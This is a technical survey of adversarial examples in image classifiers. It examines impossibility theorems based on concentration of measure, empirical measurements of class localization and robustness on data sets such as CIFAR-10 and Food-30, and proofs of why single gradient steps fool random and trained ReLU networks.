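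They consider any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to class c. A random image from that class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The paper prints 2π in the exponent of this formula, but the inequality it comes from gives π, as in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' version.)

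The proof again uses expansion. The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so the points within ε of them fill nearly all of it. The safe points occupy the small remaining volume, and the probability that a point drawn from class c is safe is at most U times that volume.

If U = 1, a change of 1 is enough for more than 99% of images. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, but the cube's diagonal grows with it, from 55 for a CIFAR-10 image to 388 for a 224×224 one. A change of 1, spread evenly, therefore moves each colour value by about 4.6 levels in the CIFAR-10 image and by less than one level in the larger image.

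The guarantee weakens quickly as the classes become more compact. Suppose every colour value in a class's images lies in the lower half of its range. The class's density is then at least 2^d, and for a CIFAR-10 image the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 23 between two random points in the cube. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on how compact real classes are.

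The result is also weak for ℓ∞ changes. A classifier could look at a single colour value and choose a class by whether that value is above or below 0.5. An attacker can flip its output on any image with an ℓ2 change of about 0.5 or less. This changes only one value, so the ℓ∞ size is also up to 0.5, far beyond the standard budget. A theorem about every classifier on the cube has to cover this one, so it can't guarantee that small ℓ∞ changes will flip the output for most images when there are two equally large classes.

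Shafahi and colleagues get a slightly stronger result when each class fills only a small part of the cube. If a class is spread uniformly over a tenth of the cube, their tighter formula implies that at least 13% of its images are vulnerable at 8/255, a figure that doesn't grow with the dimension.

The theorem is stronger for attacks that change only a few values. If U = 1, then at least 99% of CIFAR-10 images are either already misclassified or can be given a different label by an attacker who replaces up to 128 of their 3,072 values.

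They also prove that enlarging the digits doesn't make the best possible classifier easier to fool, as Tanay and Griffin found for a linear classifier. If each pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier and the ℓ2 norm of the image both grow by a factor of exactly b. The bound U grows fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. In their experiments, ordinary training still produced networks that were much easier to fool on the larger digits. After adversarial training, the tolerated change doubled each time the width of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra weakness on these digits came from the training method.

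A classifier could avoid the theorem's conclusion by leaving most of the cube unlabeled. An attacker would then have no guarantee of finding another class nearby, but might still push images into the unlabeled region.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues assume that images come from a generator g, instead of assuming that they fill the cube. The generator turns k independent Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. It must be smooth, meaning that moving the latent vector by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

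Any classifier of pictures also divides up the space of latent vectors, and an isoperimetric inequality holds for Gaussian distributions too. There, half-spaces take the place of caps. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of pictures within η of a picture with a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this comes to 83%. A latent vector is typically about √k long, and Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures to have the same average length. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of a picture's length if k = 100, and 2% if k = 10,000. The number of pixels does not affect these figures, so a huge picture from a generator with few latent numbers may need a large change.

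The guarantee is a best case for the defender, which a classifier reaches only if its boundary in the latent space is flat. Classifiers whose boundaries cut this space into many pieces are far less robust. Fawzi and colleagues use the example of a checkerboard with cells of side 1. By their formula, in 100 latent dimensions, at least 99% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of a cell with the other label. Only 4% are that close to a single flat boundary through the middle.

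The theorem also helps explain why one altered picture can fool several classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of pictures and no class is too large, the share of pictures with a single small change that alters both answers is at least the guarantee above minus 2δ. With 5% disagreement, at least 73% of pictures have a change of size 2L that alters both answers.

In these results, the changed picture is also one that the generator can produce. An attacker who can use other pictures too might need a smaller change, but a defender can ensure that it is at least half as large by giving every input the label of the nearest picture that the generator can produce.

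Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem's limit with the robustness of real networks, using a generator with 100 latent numbers trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem guarantees that, for a quarter of the generated pictures, a change of no more than 10% of the picture's length is enough to change the label. The measured figures were 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and 0.02% for an ordinary network with a similar design. The theorem allows far more robustness than either network had, so their weakness must have some further cause. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When Fawzi and colleagues measured changes to the latent vector, which avoids that estimate, the limit was only about four times what the adversarially trained network achieved.

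The guarantee covers every way of labelling the pictures, including a person's. If a smooth generator with many latent numbers produced natural images, small changes would alter people's answers too. A perfect classifier would be vulnerable only in the sense that pictures from different classes lay close together, and it would label both correctly. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people do resist small changes, no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. Other generators can leave gaps between the classes, for example by using a separate function for each class.

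## Do real images fit the assumptions of the impossibility theorems?

Real images mostly don't fit the theorems' assumptions. The theorems require images to be spread out through a sphere or a cube, or to come from a very smooth generator, so that any sizeable error set lies close to nearly every image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, researchers have found possible error sets that stay far from almost all other images. Classes of photographs also fill so little of the cube that the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for them. Yet in a 2026 experiment with 192 networks, attacks on larger pictures succeeded with smaller changes per colour value.

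### Error sets that barely grow

An image is at risk from an attacker with budget ε if it lies within ε of an input that the classifier gets wrong. For a given error rate and ε, the distribution of images alone determines the smallest possible share of images at risk.

No search can cover all possible sets, so *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) looked only at sets with a simple shape. For ℓ∞ attacks, it drew boxes around dense clusters of training images and treated everything outside them as errors. It then counted the test images that lay outside the boxes or within ε of the outside. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead treated everything on one side of a flat boundary as errors. The table gives the share of test images in the error set before and after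 it grows by ε.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Apart from sampling error, each of these results is an existence proof. A CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified only the images in the half-space would have 93.7% robust accuracy at the standard perturbation budget.

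Real networks do much worse. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 set that grew from 14% to 29%, whereas PGD raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network from 13% to 53%. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network had 10.7% errors under attack, and the half-space result of 1.75% shows that this was not close to the best possible. The boxes had suggested that it was, because the set found with them reached 8.3%.

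Prescott and colleagues also tested both searches on Gaussian noise with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. A set that contains half the probability must grow to contain at least 84.13% when each number can change by one standard deviation. The half-space search found a set that grew to 84.18%, while the box search found no set that stayed below 100%.

Overall brightness shows how such a set can exist. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly the darkest 5% of photographs. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can shift the average brightness by at most 8 levels, so only photographs near the cut-off can be pushed into the darkest 5%. If the values in a CIFAR-10 picture were independent and uniformly random, its average would typically be within one or two levels of the middle of the range, and a shift of 8 levels would carry almost every picture past the cut-off.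 The averages of real photographs vary much more because their pixels tend to be light or dark together.

### Would a trained network make those errors?

No ordinary training method would produce a network that fails on all dark pictures and nothing else. Prescott and colleagues caution that the classifier they describe may not be learnable. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation ignores labels. In their example of two Gaussian clusters, one per class, the error set that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, where every input is easy to classify. A trained classifier would be more likely to fail between the clusters.

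They therefore searched only among error sets whose images people find ambiguous. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they took the labels that many people had given it and computed

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

This score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same different label. It averaged less than 0.1 over the whole test set, and between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust networks got wrong. When Zhang and Evans required an average score of at least 0.17, the best robust accuracy they found for a classifier that misclassifies 8% of clean images fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

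Their search doesn't prove that 82% is a limit on what such a classifier can achieve, though they treat it as one. It found one ambiguous set that grows slowly, and a better search might find another that grows more slowly, just as half-spaces improved on boxes. Even so, ambiguous images seem to account for more of the networks' failures than concentration does.

### How far apart the classes are

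Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between images from different classes (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020). The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so they differ by 54 levels in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the standard perturbation budget. The closest pairs in MNIST, SVHN and a nine-class version of ImageNet were also more than two budgets apart, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were similar.

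If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. After a change of size r, an image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its label can change only in an exact tie.

The theorem requires a gap between the complete classes, including images nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. Their absence is weak evidence in high dimensions, where samples are far apart even when the classes are not. Suppose someone picks 50,000 random points in the CIFAR-10 cube and labels them by coin toss. The chance that two given points differ by less than 0.9 in every value is about 4 in 10¹⁴, so the smallest of the 1.25 billion distances would almost certainly exceed 0.9. These randomly labelled classes would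 appear more than four times as far apart as the real ones.

Human vision is better evidence that robust classification is possible. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people classify natural images very well, though not perfectly, under small ℓ2 attacks. If that is right, natural images can't make robustness impossible. But this evidence is only partial, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and use it to attack them as they would a network. Even Bartoldson and colleagues showed their viewers only images designed to fool a network.

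### What a robust classifier requires

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if most of a class's probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, and they prove another condition that guarantees one exists. They call a distribution that meets the first condition "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. The impossibility theorems rely on concentration of measure, and they no longer rule out a robust classifier when the data are localized enough.

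The proof is short. Scale the inputs so that they all fit in a ball B of radius 1. Let A be the region that a classifier assigns to some class, and let S be the part of A that no attack of size ε can move out of A. If S grows by ε in every direction, it still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of enlarged sets, then gives

Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/d) + ε · Vol(B)^(1/d).

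Since A is no larger than B, it follows that

Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · Vol(A) ≤ e^(−εd) · Vol(A).

If the classifier's error rate under attack is at most δ, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability inside such a region S.

The smallest ball containing the CIFAR-10 cube has a radius of 27.7, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.018 when the ball is scaled to radius 1. The safe region can then have at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume of A. This limit is less severe than it looks, because shortening every side of the cube by 1.8% reduces its volume by the same factor. Localization is therefore easy to achieve in high dimensions, and it does not show whether the classes overlap.

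A robust classifier is guaranteed to exist if the classes overlap little enough. Suppose each class has a core that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most η of its probability lies within 2ε of another class's core. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + η under attacks of size ε. It assigns to each class the points that are within ε of that class's core and no other. The theorem doesn't provide a way to learn this classifier from examples.

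Pal and colleagues use an example on a sphere to show why the impossibility results don't rule out a robust classifier for such data. One class has distances from a chosen point P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, which packs it so tightly around P that its density has no upper bound. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The impossibility theorem for this sphere depends on the maximum density, so it guarantees nothing here. A single flat cut separates the classes, and an attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across it. In high dimensions, almost none of the other class is close enough to the cut to be pushed across.

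### How little of the cube a class fills

To find out whether photographs are localized, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used three data sets with large originals:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They shrank every image to several sizes, so that the number of dimensions changed while the subject stayed the same. For each class, they then measured the smallest box that holds all its images, with edges along the directions in which the class varies (its principal components). Their measure of localization is

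λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

The box's typical edge has length e^(−λ), while the edges of the cube of all possible images have length 1. If λ stays above some positive constant as d grows, the box's volume shrinks exponentially.

| Images in the box | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
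| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For the average VegSeed class, the typical edge falls from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. Among the food classes, pizza fills the largest box at every image size and beignets the smallest.

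These values make Shafahi and colleagues' bound useless. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λd) must have a maximum density U of at least e^(λd). If γ is the mean squared change per colour value, so that the total ℓ2 change is √(dγ), the guaranteed share of vulnerable images is at most

1 − e^(−d(πγ − λ))/(2π√(dγ)).

This is far below zero unless πγ is about as large as λ. With λ = 0.80, γ would have to be about 0.25, which means typical changes of half the full range. The attacks described below needed a γ of less than 0.001. For VegSeed at 64×64, the formula gives 1 minus a number with more than 9,000 digits.

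The rise in λ with image size is less certain than this conclusion. A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 versions per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. That gives about ten images per dimension at 32×32 but barely more than one at 96×96, which makes the box too thin in many directions. For independent Gaussian data, the shortage would inflate the rise in λ by at most about 0.4. Versions of the same 300 seed photographs are far from independent, so the effect could be larger. But the bound fails for any λ above roughly 0.002, and sampling seems unlikely to account for all of the measured values.

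The common box, which contains the images of all classes, is also small, so much of the localization is common to all the images in a data set. For ResynthDB at 96×96, a typical edge of a class's box is about 79% as long as that of the common box. These measurements don't show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

### Attacks on larger pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked networks trained on images of 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. They used MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each of these four architectures had a version with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one with JPEG compression of the input, and one in which another network removed noise from the input. Across four image sizes and three data sets, this made 192 networks.

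The attack was PGD with a budget large enough not to constrain it, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change, γ, that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives γ for the most robust network at each size, along with the corresponding total ℓ2 length, √(dγ).

| Data set | Measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
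|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change (×10⁻⁵) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change (×10⁻⁵) | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change (×10⁻⁵) | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| | ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

From the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 23-fold on ResynthDB.

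Only the Food-30 figures follow a single network, the adversarially trained ResNet-50. On VegSeed, an EfficientNet was the most robust at 64×64 and the ResNet-50 at the other sizes. The ResNet-50's own figure fell less than 6-fold. On ResynthDB, three networks were the most robust at different sizes. The adversarially trained MobileNet that was the most robust at 64×64 became about 340 times easier to fool by this measure, a much larger change than the 23-fold fall in the figure for the most robust network at each size.

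### In what sense are larger pictures easier to attack?

A 400×400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one, so the total ℓ2 length of the attack grows unless the mean squared change per value falls at least 39-fold. On Food-30, the ℓ2 length grew from 2.0 to 5.2, so an attacker limited to a fixed ℓ2 length would find the larger pictures harder to attack. They were easier to attack only in the sense that each value needed to change less. The root-mean-square change fell from 4.5 levels to 1.9. This per-value measure is usually more relevant for images, because a picture's own ℓ2 length also grows with its size. On ResynthDB, some networks became easier to fool by both measures. For the MobileNet, the ℓ2 length of the attack fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

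A classifier could avoid this fall on larger pictures by averaging each 4×4 block of pixels, which reduces a 256×256 picture to 64×64, and then applying the network trained on small pictures. To shift a block's average, an attacker must shift its 16 pixels by that amount on average, so the mean squared change must be at least as large as on the small picture. For Food-30, the required change would stay near 32 × 10⁻⁵ instead of falling to 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. This is approximate, because the experiment shrank images by bilinear interpolation, not by averaging. The classifier would have the clean accuracy of the small-picture network, which was typically lower. The networks trained on larger pictures probably gained accuracy from fine detail that small changes can disturb.

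Adversarially trained networks withstood at least as much change per pixel after Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the digits in their test. They also compared digits enlarged to 56×56, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both data sets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which are less tightly packed in the cube.

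The networks' starting weights are another possible cause. Shafahi and colleagues cite *Adversarial vulnerability of neural networks increases with input dimension* (2018), in which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of untrained networks with random weights grows large in high dimensions. This constant is the maximum rate at which a network's output can change with its input, so it limits the size of the gradient.

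A single unit with random weights shows why the choice of norm matters. Networks commonly start with weights of variance about 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep the output a similar size for any d. With such weights, the effect of an ℓ∞ change of fixed size grows with √d, but the effect of an ℓ2 change of fixed length does not. If trained networks behaved the same way and the gap between classes stayed fixed, the mean squared change needed to cross that gap would fall in proportion to 1/d, or 39-fold between 64×64 and 400×400 images. For the most robust networks, it fell by less than that on all three data sets, though it fell by more for several weaker networks on ResynthDB.

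The effect occurs even when the network's input size is fixed. The CLIP classifier resizes every picture to 224×224, yet on Food-30 the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version fell 6.5-fold as the pictures got larger. Larger pictures probably help the attacker here because they can carry finer patterns, whereas any change to a 64×64 picture becomes smooth when CLIP enlarges it.

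Weak adversarial training may explain part of the fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took ordinarily trained networks and trained them further on a mix of clean and attacked images. Their attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped at the first error, instead of seeking the highest loss within a budget as Mądry and colleagues do. If each step had a fixed ℓ2 length, as is usual for this kind of PGD, the attack moved each training image by at most 2.0 in total, whatever the picture size. The maximum mean squared change would then be 39 times smaller at 400×400 than at 64×64, so the larger pictures would have received much weaker training per value. Weak training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the undefended Food-30 networks also became 6.5 to 28 times easier to fool.

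All the results also come from a single attack, PGD, which may have missed smaller changes that fool the networks, especially where JPEG compression or noise removal made its gradient less reliable. The most robust network on ResynthDB at 400×400 was a CLIP classifier with JPEG compression.

### Attacks that choose the wrong answer

A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "pizza", instead of any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem about the cube to such attacks. They assume that the classifier assigns at least a share V of the cube to every class, and that V does not shrink as d grows.

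The proof expands the target region twice. The first expansion makes it fill at least half of the cube, which takes an ℓ2 distance of about

√(ln(1/V)/π).

The second makes it fill nearly all of the cube, as in the untargeted case. With V = 1/30, choosing the label adds about 1.04 to the ℓ2 distance in any dimension, so the extra change per value approaches zero as the number of values grows.

This theorem has the same weakness for photographs as the original, because it also depends on U. Its assumption about V is doubtful too. With 30 classes, the average region fills 1/30 of the cube, but most of the cube looks like noise, and a classifier may assign nearly all of it to a few classes.

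Targeted attacks on the most robust networks worked for every pair of original and target classes in the experiments. On Food-30, they needed on average 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks at 64×64 and 2.6 times at 400×400. For the hardest target, the ratio fell from 5.5 to 4.4. VegSeed showed a similar decline, but on ResynthDB the average ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9.

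Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the results consistent with their theorem because the difference in mean squared change shrank on every data set. But on Food-30, the extra total ℓ2 length needed to choose the label grew from 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theorem's extra distance is the same in every dimension.

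## Why do a few gradient steps suffice to find an error?

Gradient attacks work quickly because a network's output changes almost linearly over short distances. The gradient at the image therefore stays accurate for most of the attack, and following it soon leads across the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) points out that the theorems about spheres and cubes explain why errors lie close to most inputs, but not why such a simple attack finds them. Closeness alone isn't enough, since random noise almost never finds an error even at twice the length of the attack's perturbation.

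Mathematicians have proved that a single gradient step is enough to find an error in an untrained network, whose weights are random. Their results for trained networks are weaker and do not cover adversarial training.

### One step in a random network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of k units:

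f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))/√k.

The sign of f(x) gives the class. Each unit computes a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the input values and applies an activation function ψ, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/d, so the vector has a length of about 1. The input x has length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1.

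Three estimates then show that a short step is enough:

- The output is about 1 in size. Each w·x is a standard Gaussian number, so the k units contribute terms of ordinary size with random signs. Such a sum grows like √k, and the division by √k cancels this growth.
- The gradient has a length of about 1. It is the sum of the vectors aᵢψ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ, divided by √k, and the same cancellation applies.
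- The gradient barely changes nearby. A move of length 1 typically changes each w·x by only about 1/√d. If ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by about 1/√d too, apart from a logarithmic factor. With ReLU, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. In 3,072 dimensions, a move of length 1 in a fixed direction switches about 0.6% of them.

The output is about 1 and the slope stays at about 1, so a step of length around 1 reaches the boundary, and a slightly longer one flips the output's sign. The input has length √d, so a step of length 1 is only 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224×224 one.

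The output of a wide ReLU network has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and its gradient has a length of about the same value. The distance to the boundary is therefore distributed roughly like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, so a step of length 2 flips the sign of the output in about 95% of such networks.

A random linear function behaves the same way, and Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorem as confirming the linear explanation proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues. The argument holds for any fixed input, whatever the distribution of the data. The weakness comes from the network, so it can occur even when a robust classifier exists.

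### How far the theorems reach

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. With high probability, a path of length ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to flip the sign of the network's output. The proof shows that the gradient stays large along the path because too few units switch off over such a short distance to shrink it much.

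Later papers relaxed the conditions on width. Bubeck and colleagues showed that one gradient step is enough in a network with one hidden layer. With a smooth activation, the layer can have any large width that is subexponential in d. With ReLU, the width can range from about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) units.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. Its bound on the step size grows exponentially with the number of layers. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, but Montanari and Wu needed to show this only along the gradient.

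*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. It covers random ReLU networks of this type with any fixed number of layers. For activations with ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any weights chosen independently of it.

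Daniely's proof uses the fact that rotating the first layer's random weights leaves their distribution unchanged. A fixed input is therefore as likely to lie near the boundary of a random network as a randomly rotated input is to lie near the boundary of a fixed network. Concentration of measure then shows that an error is nearby, but the proof gives no method for finding it. The rotation also acts only on the values at a single position, and a colour photograph has three values per position, far too few for a useful guarantee.

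The other theorems also describe very large networks. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that every layer, including the input, has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) values, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest layer's size and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, each layer would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ values. If the constants in Bubeck and colleagues' ReLU theorem were 1, no network width would meet its conditions for CIFAR-10 or 224×224 images.

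Experiments are better evidence for networks of realistic size. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random inputs on each of 100 random networks. With one hidden layer, and with both d and k above 50, a single gradient step flipped the output's sign every time. The required step size stayed roughly constant as d and k grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, although deeper ones needed larger d and k before every attack succeeded.

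### Very deep random networks

Some limit on depth is still necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input of a given length if it has at least d³ layers, all of the same very large width, where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ is about 29 billion. Each layer shrinks the angle between inputs, so two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 after two. A network this deep has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same answer, which also makes it useless as a classifier.

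Montanari and Wu consider a very deep random network that gives each answer to a substantial share of inputs. If the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, the isoperimetric inequality still implies that most of them lie near the boundary between answers. But the function becomes rougher as layers are added, so they expect a single gradient step to be less likely to cross that boundary. Such a network could have errors close to nearly every input, yet those errors could be hard to find.

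### What training changes

Training could in principle remove the weakness. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an error within a distance of a few units. A single data set can't show how that distance changes with the input dimension d.

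Many settings of the weights classify a training set perfectly, and gradient training tends to reach particular ones. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. For ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss, earlier work had identified part of it. If training with very small steps gets every example right, further training turns the weights towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

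where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. (Strictly, they approach a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a solution, which may not be the best one.) Training therefore favours small weights. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, so this preference looks as though it should help robustness.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training can produce a non-robust network with one hidden layer even when a robust one exists. The paper's example has d training points, one on each coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, with half in each class. A robust network for these points has one hidden unit per point, with a threshold that keeps the unit off unless the input is near that point. Changing this network's answer on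 a training point takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, or about 28 in 3,072 dimensions.

Removing the thresholds and halving the hidden units' weights leaves the network's output the same on every training point. But even a tiny move towards another point then switches that point's unit on. An attacker can move an input by 4/√d along each of the d/2 axes of the opposite class. Each of those units changes the output by only 4/d, but together they change it by 2, from +1 to −1. The whole move has length 2.83, however large d is.

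Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers every network of any width that meets the first-order conditions. The sum of the training points in one class minus the sum of those in the other is a single direction that gives adversarial perturbations for all the training points. Because this direction depends only on the training data, the same perturbation also fools other networks trained on those data, which offers another explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

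The theorem needs few training points, in nearly perpendicular directions. In 3,072 dimensions, it allows at most 1,024 even if they are exactly perpendicular, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. (A variant allows more data but restricts the points closest to violating the constraint, and guarantees the attack only for those.)

In experiments, the same direction also worked far beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions and with as many as d^1.5 points (about 31,600 when d = 1,000). One perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the answer on at least 92% of the training points. In tests with d training points, changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

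*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test examples. The data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. The number of training examples can be much larger than d. Gradient training produces a network that classifies new examples well, but a perturbation much shorter than √d flips its classification. Another network of the same type would tolerate perturbations proportional to √d.

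This theorem also has strict conditions. In 3,072 dimensions, it applies to at most nine clusters, even if their centres are exactly perpendicular and 55 from the origin, and typical points are only about 1 from their centre.

### How averaging creates a shared weak direction

An example with illustrative numbers shows why small weights and robustness can conflict. The data form 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. Centres of opposite classes are 1.41 apart, so no classifier can tolerate perturbations longer than 0.71 at every centre.

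The table compares three ReLU networks that output exactly +1 or −1 at every centre. The weight cost is the smallest ½‖θ‖² achievable by rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's function.

| Hidden units | Weight cost | Shortest change to the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| One per class, with the sum of its centres as weights | 14 | 0.10 |
| One per cluster, without a threshold | 100 | 0.14 |
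| One per cluster, with a threshold | 224 | 0.71 |

The smallest network has only two hidden units. Each unit's weights are the sum of one class's 50 cluster centres, so the unit responds to that class's average direction. To fool the network, an attacker moves the input by 0.01 away from each centre of its own class and by 0.01 towards each of the other 50. This lowers one unit's output from 1 to 0.5 and raises the other's from 0 to 0.5. The whole perturbation has length 0.01 × √100 = 0.10, and the same direction works for every cluster in the class.

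The most robust network has one unit per cluster, and each unit filters out any response below half its full strength, which keeps many small changes from adding up. The threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network do something similar for black pixels. But thresholds require larger weights, and this network's total weight size is 16 times that of the network with the smallest weights.

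### Changing the activation function

The bias also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study classes containing K subclasses in total. With ReLU, they find that hidden units tend to learn the average direction of each class, which makes the network vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√K. The 0.10 in the example, with 100 clusters, fits this pattern. With an activation they call polynomial ReLU, the units tend to learn the centres of the subclasses instead, and the network resists perturbations up to a size that does not shrink as K grows.

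Squaring each unit's output shows how this can work. Suppose the example network has one unit per cluster, no thresholds and squared outputs. After the 0.10 attack, the correct unit still outputs 0.98, while the 50 opposing units output 0.0001 each, or 0.005 in total. The shortest successful perturbation is now 0.71, the best possible. Squaring wouldn't help the network with two averaging units, which would still fail at 0.10, so the activation also has to change what the units learn.

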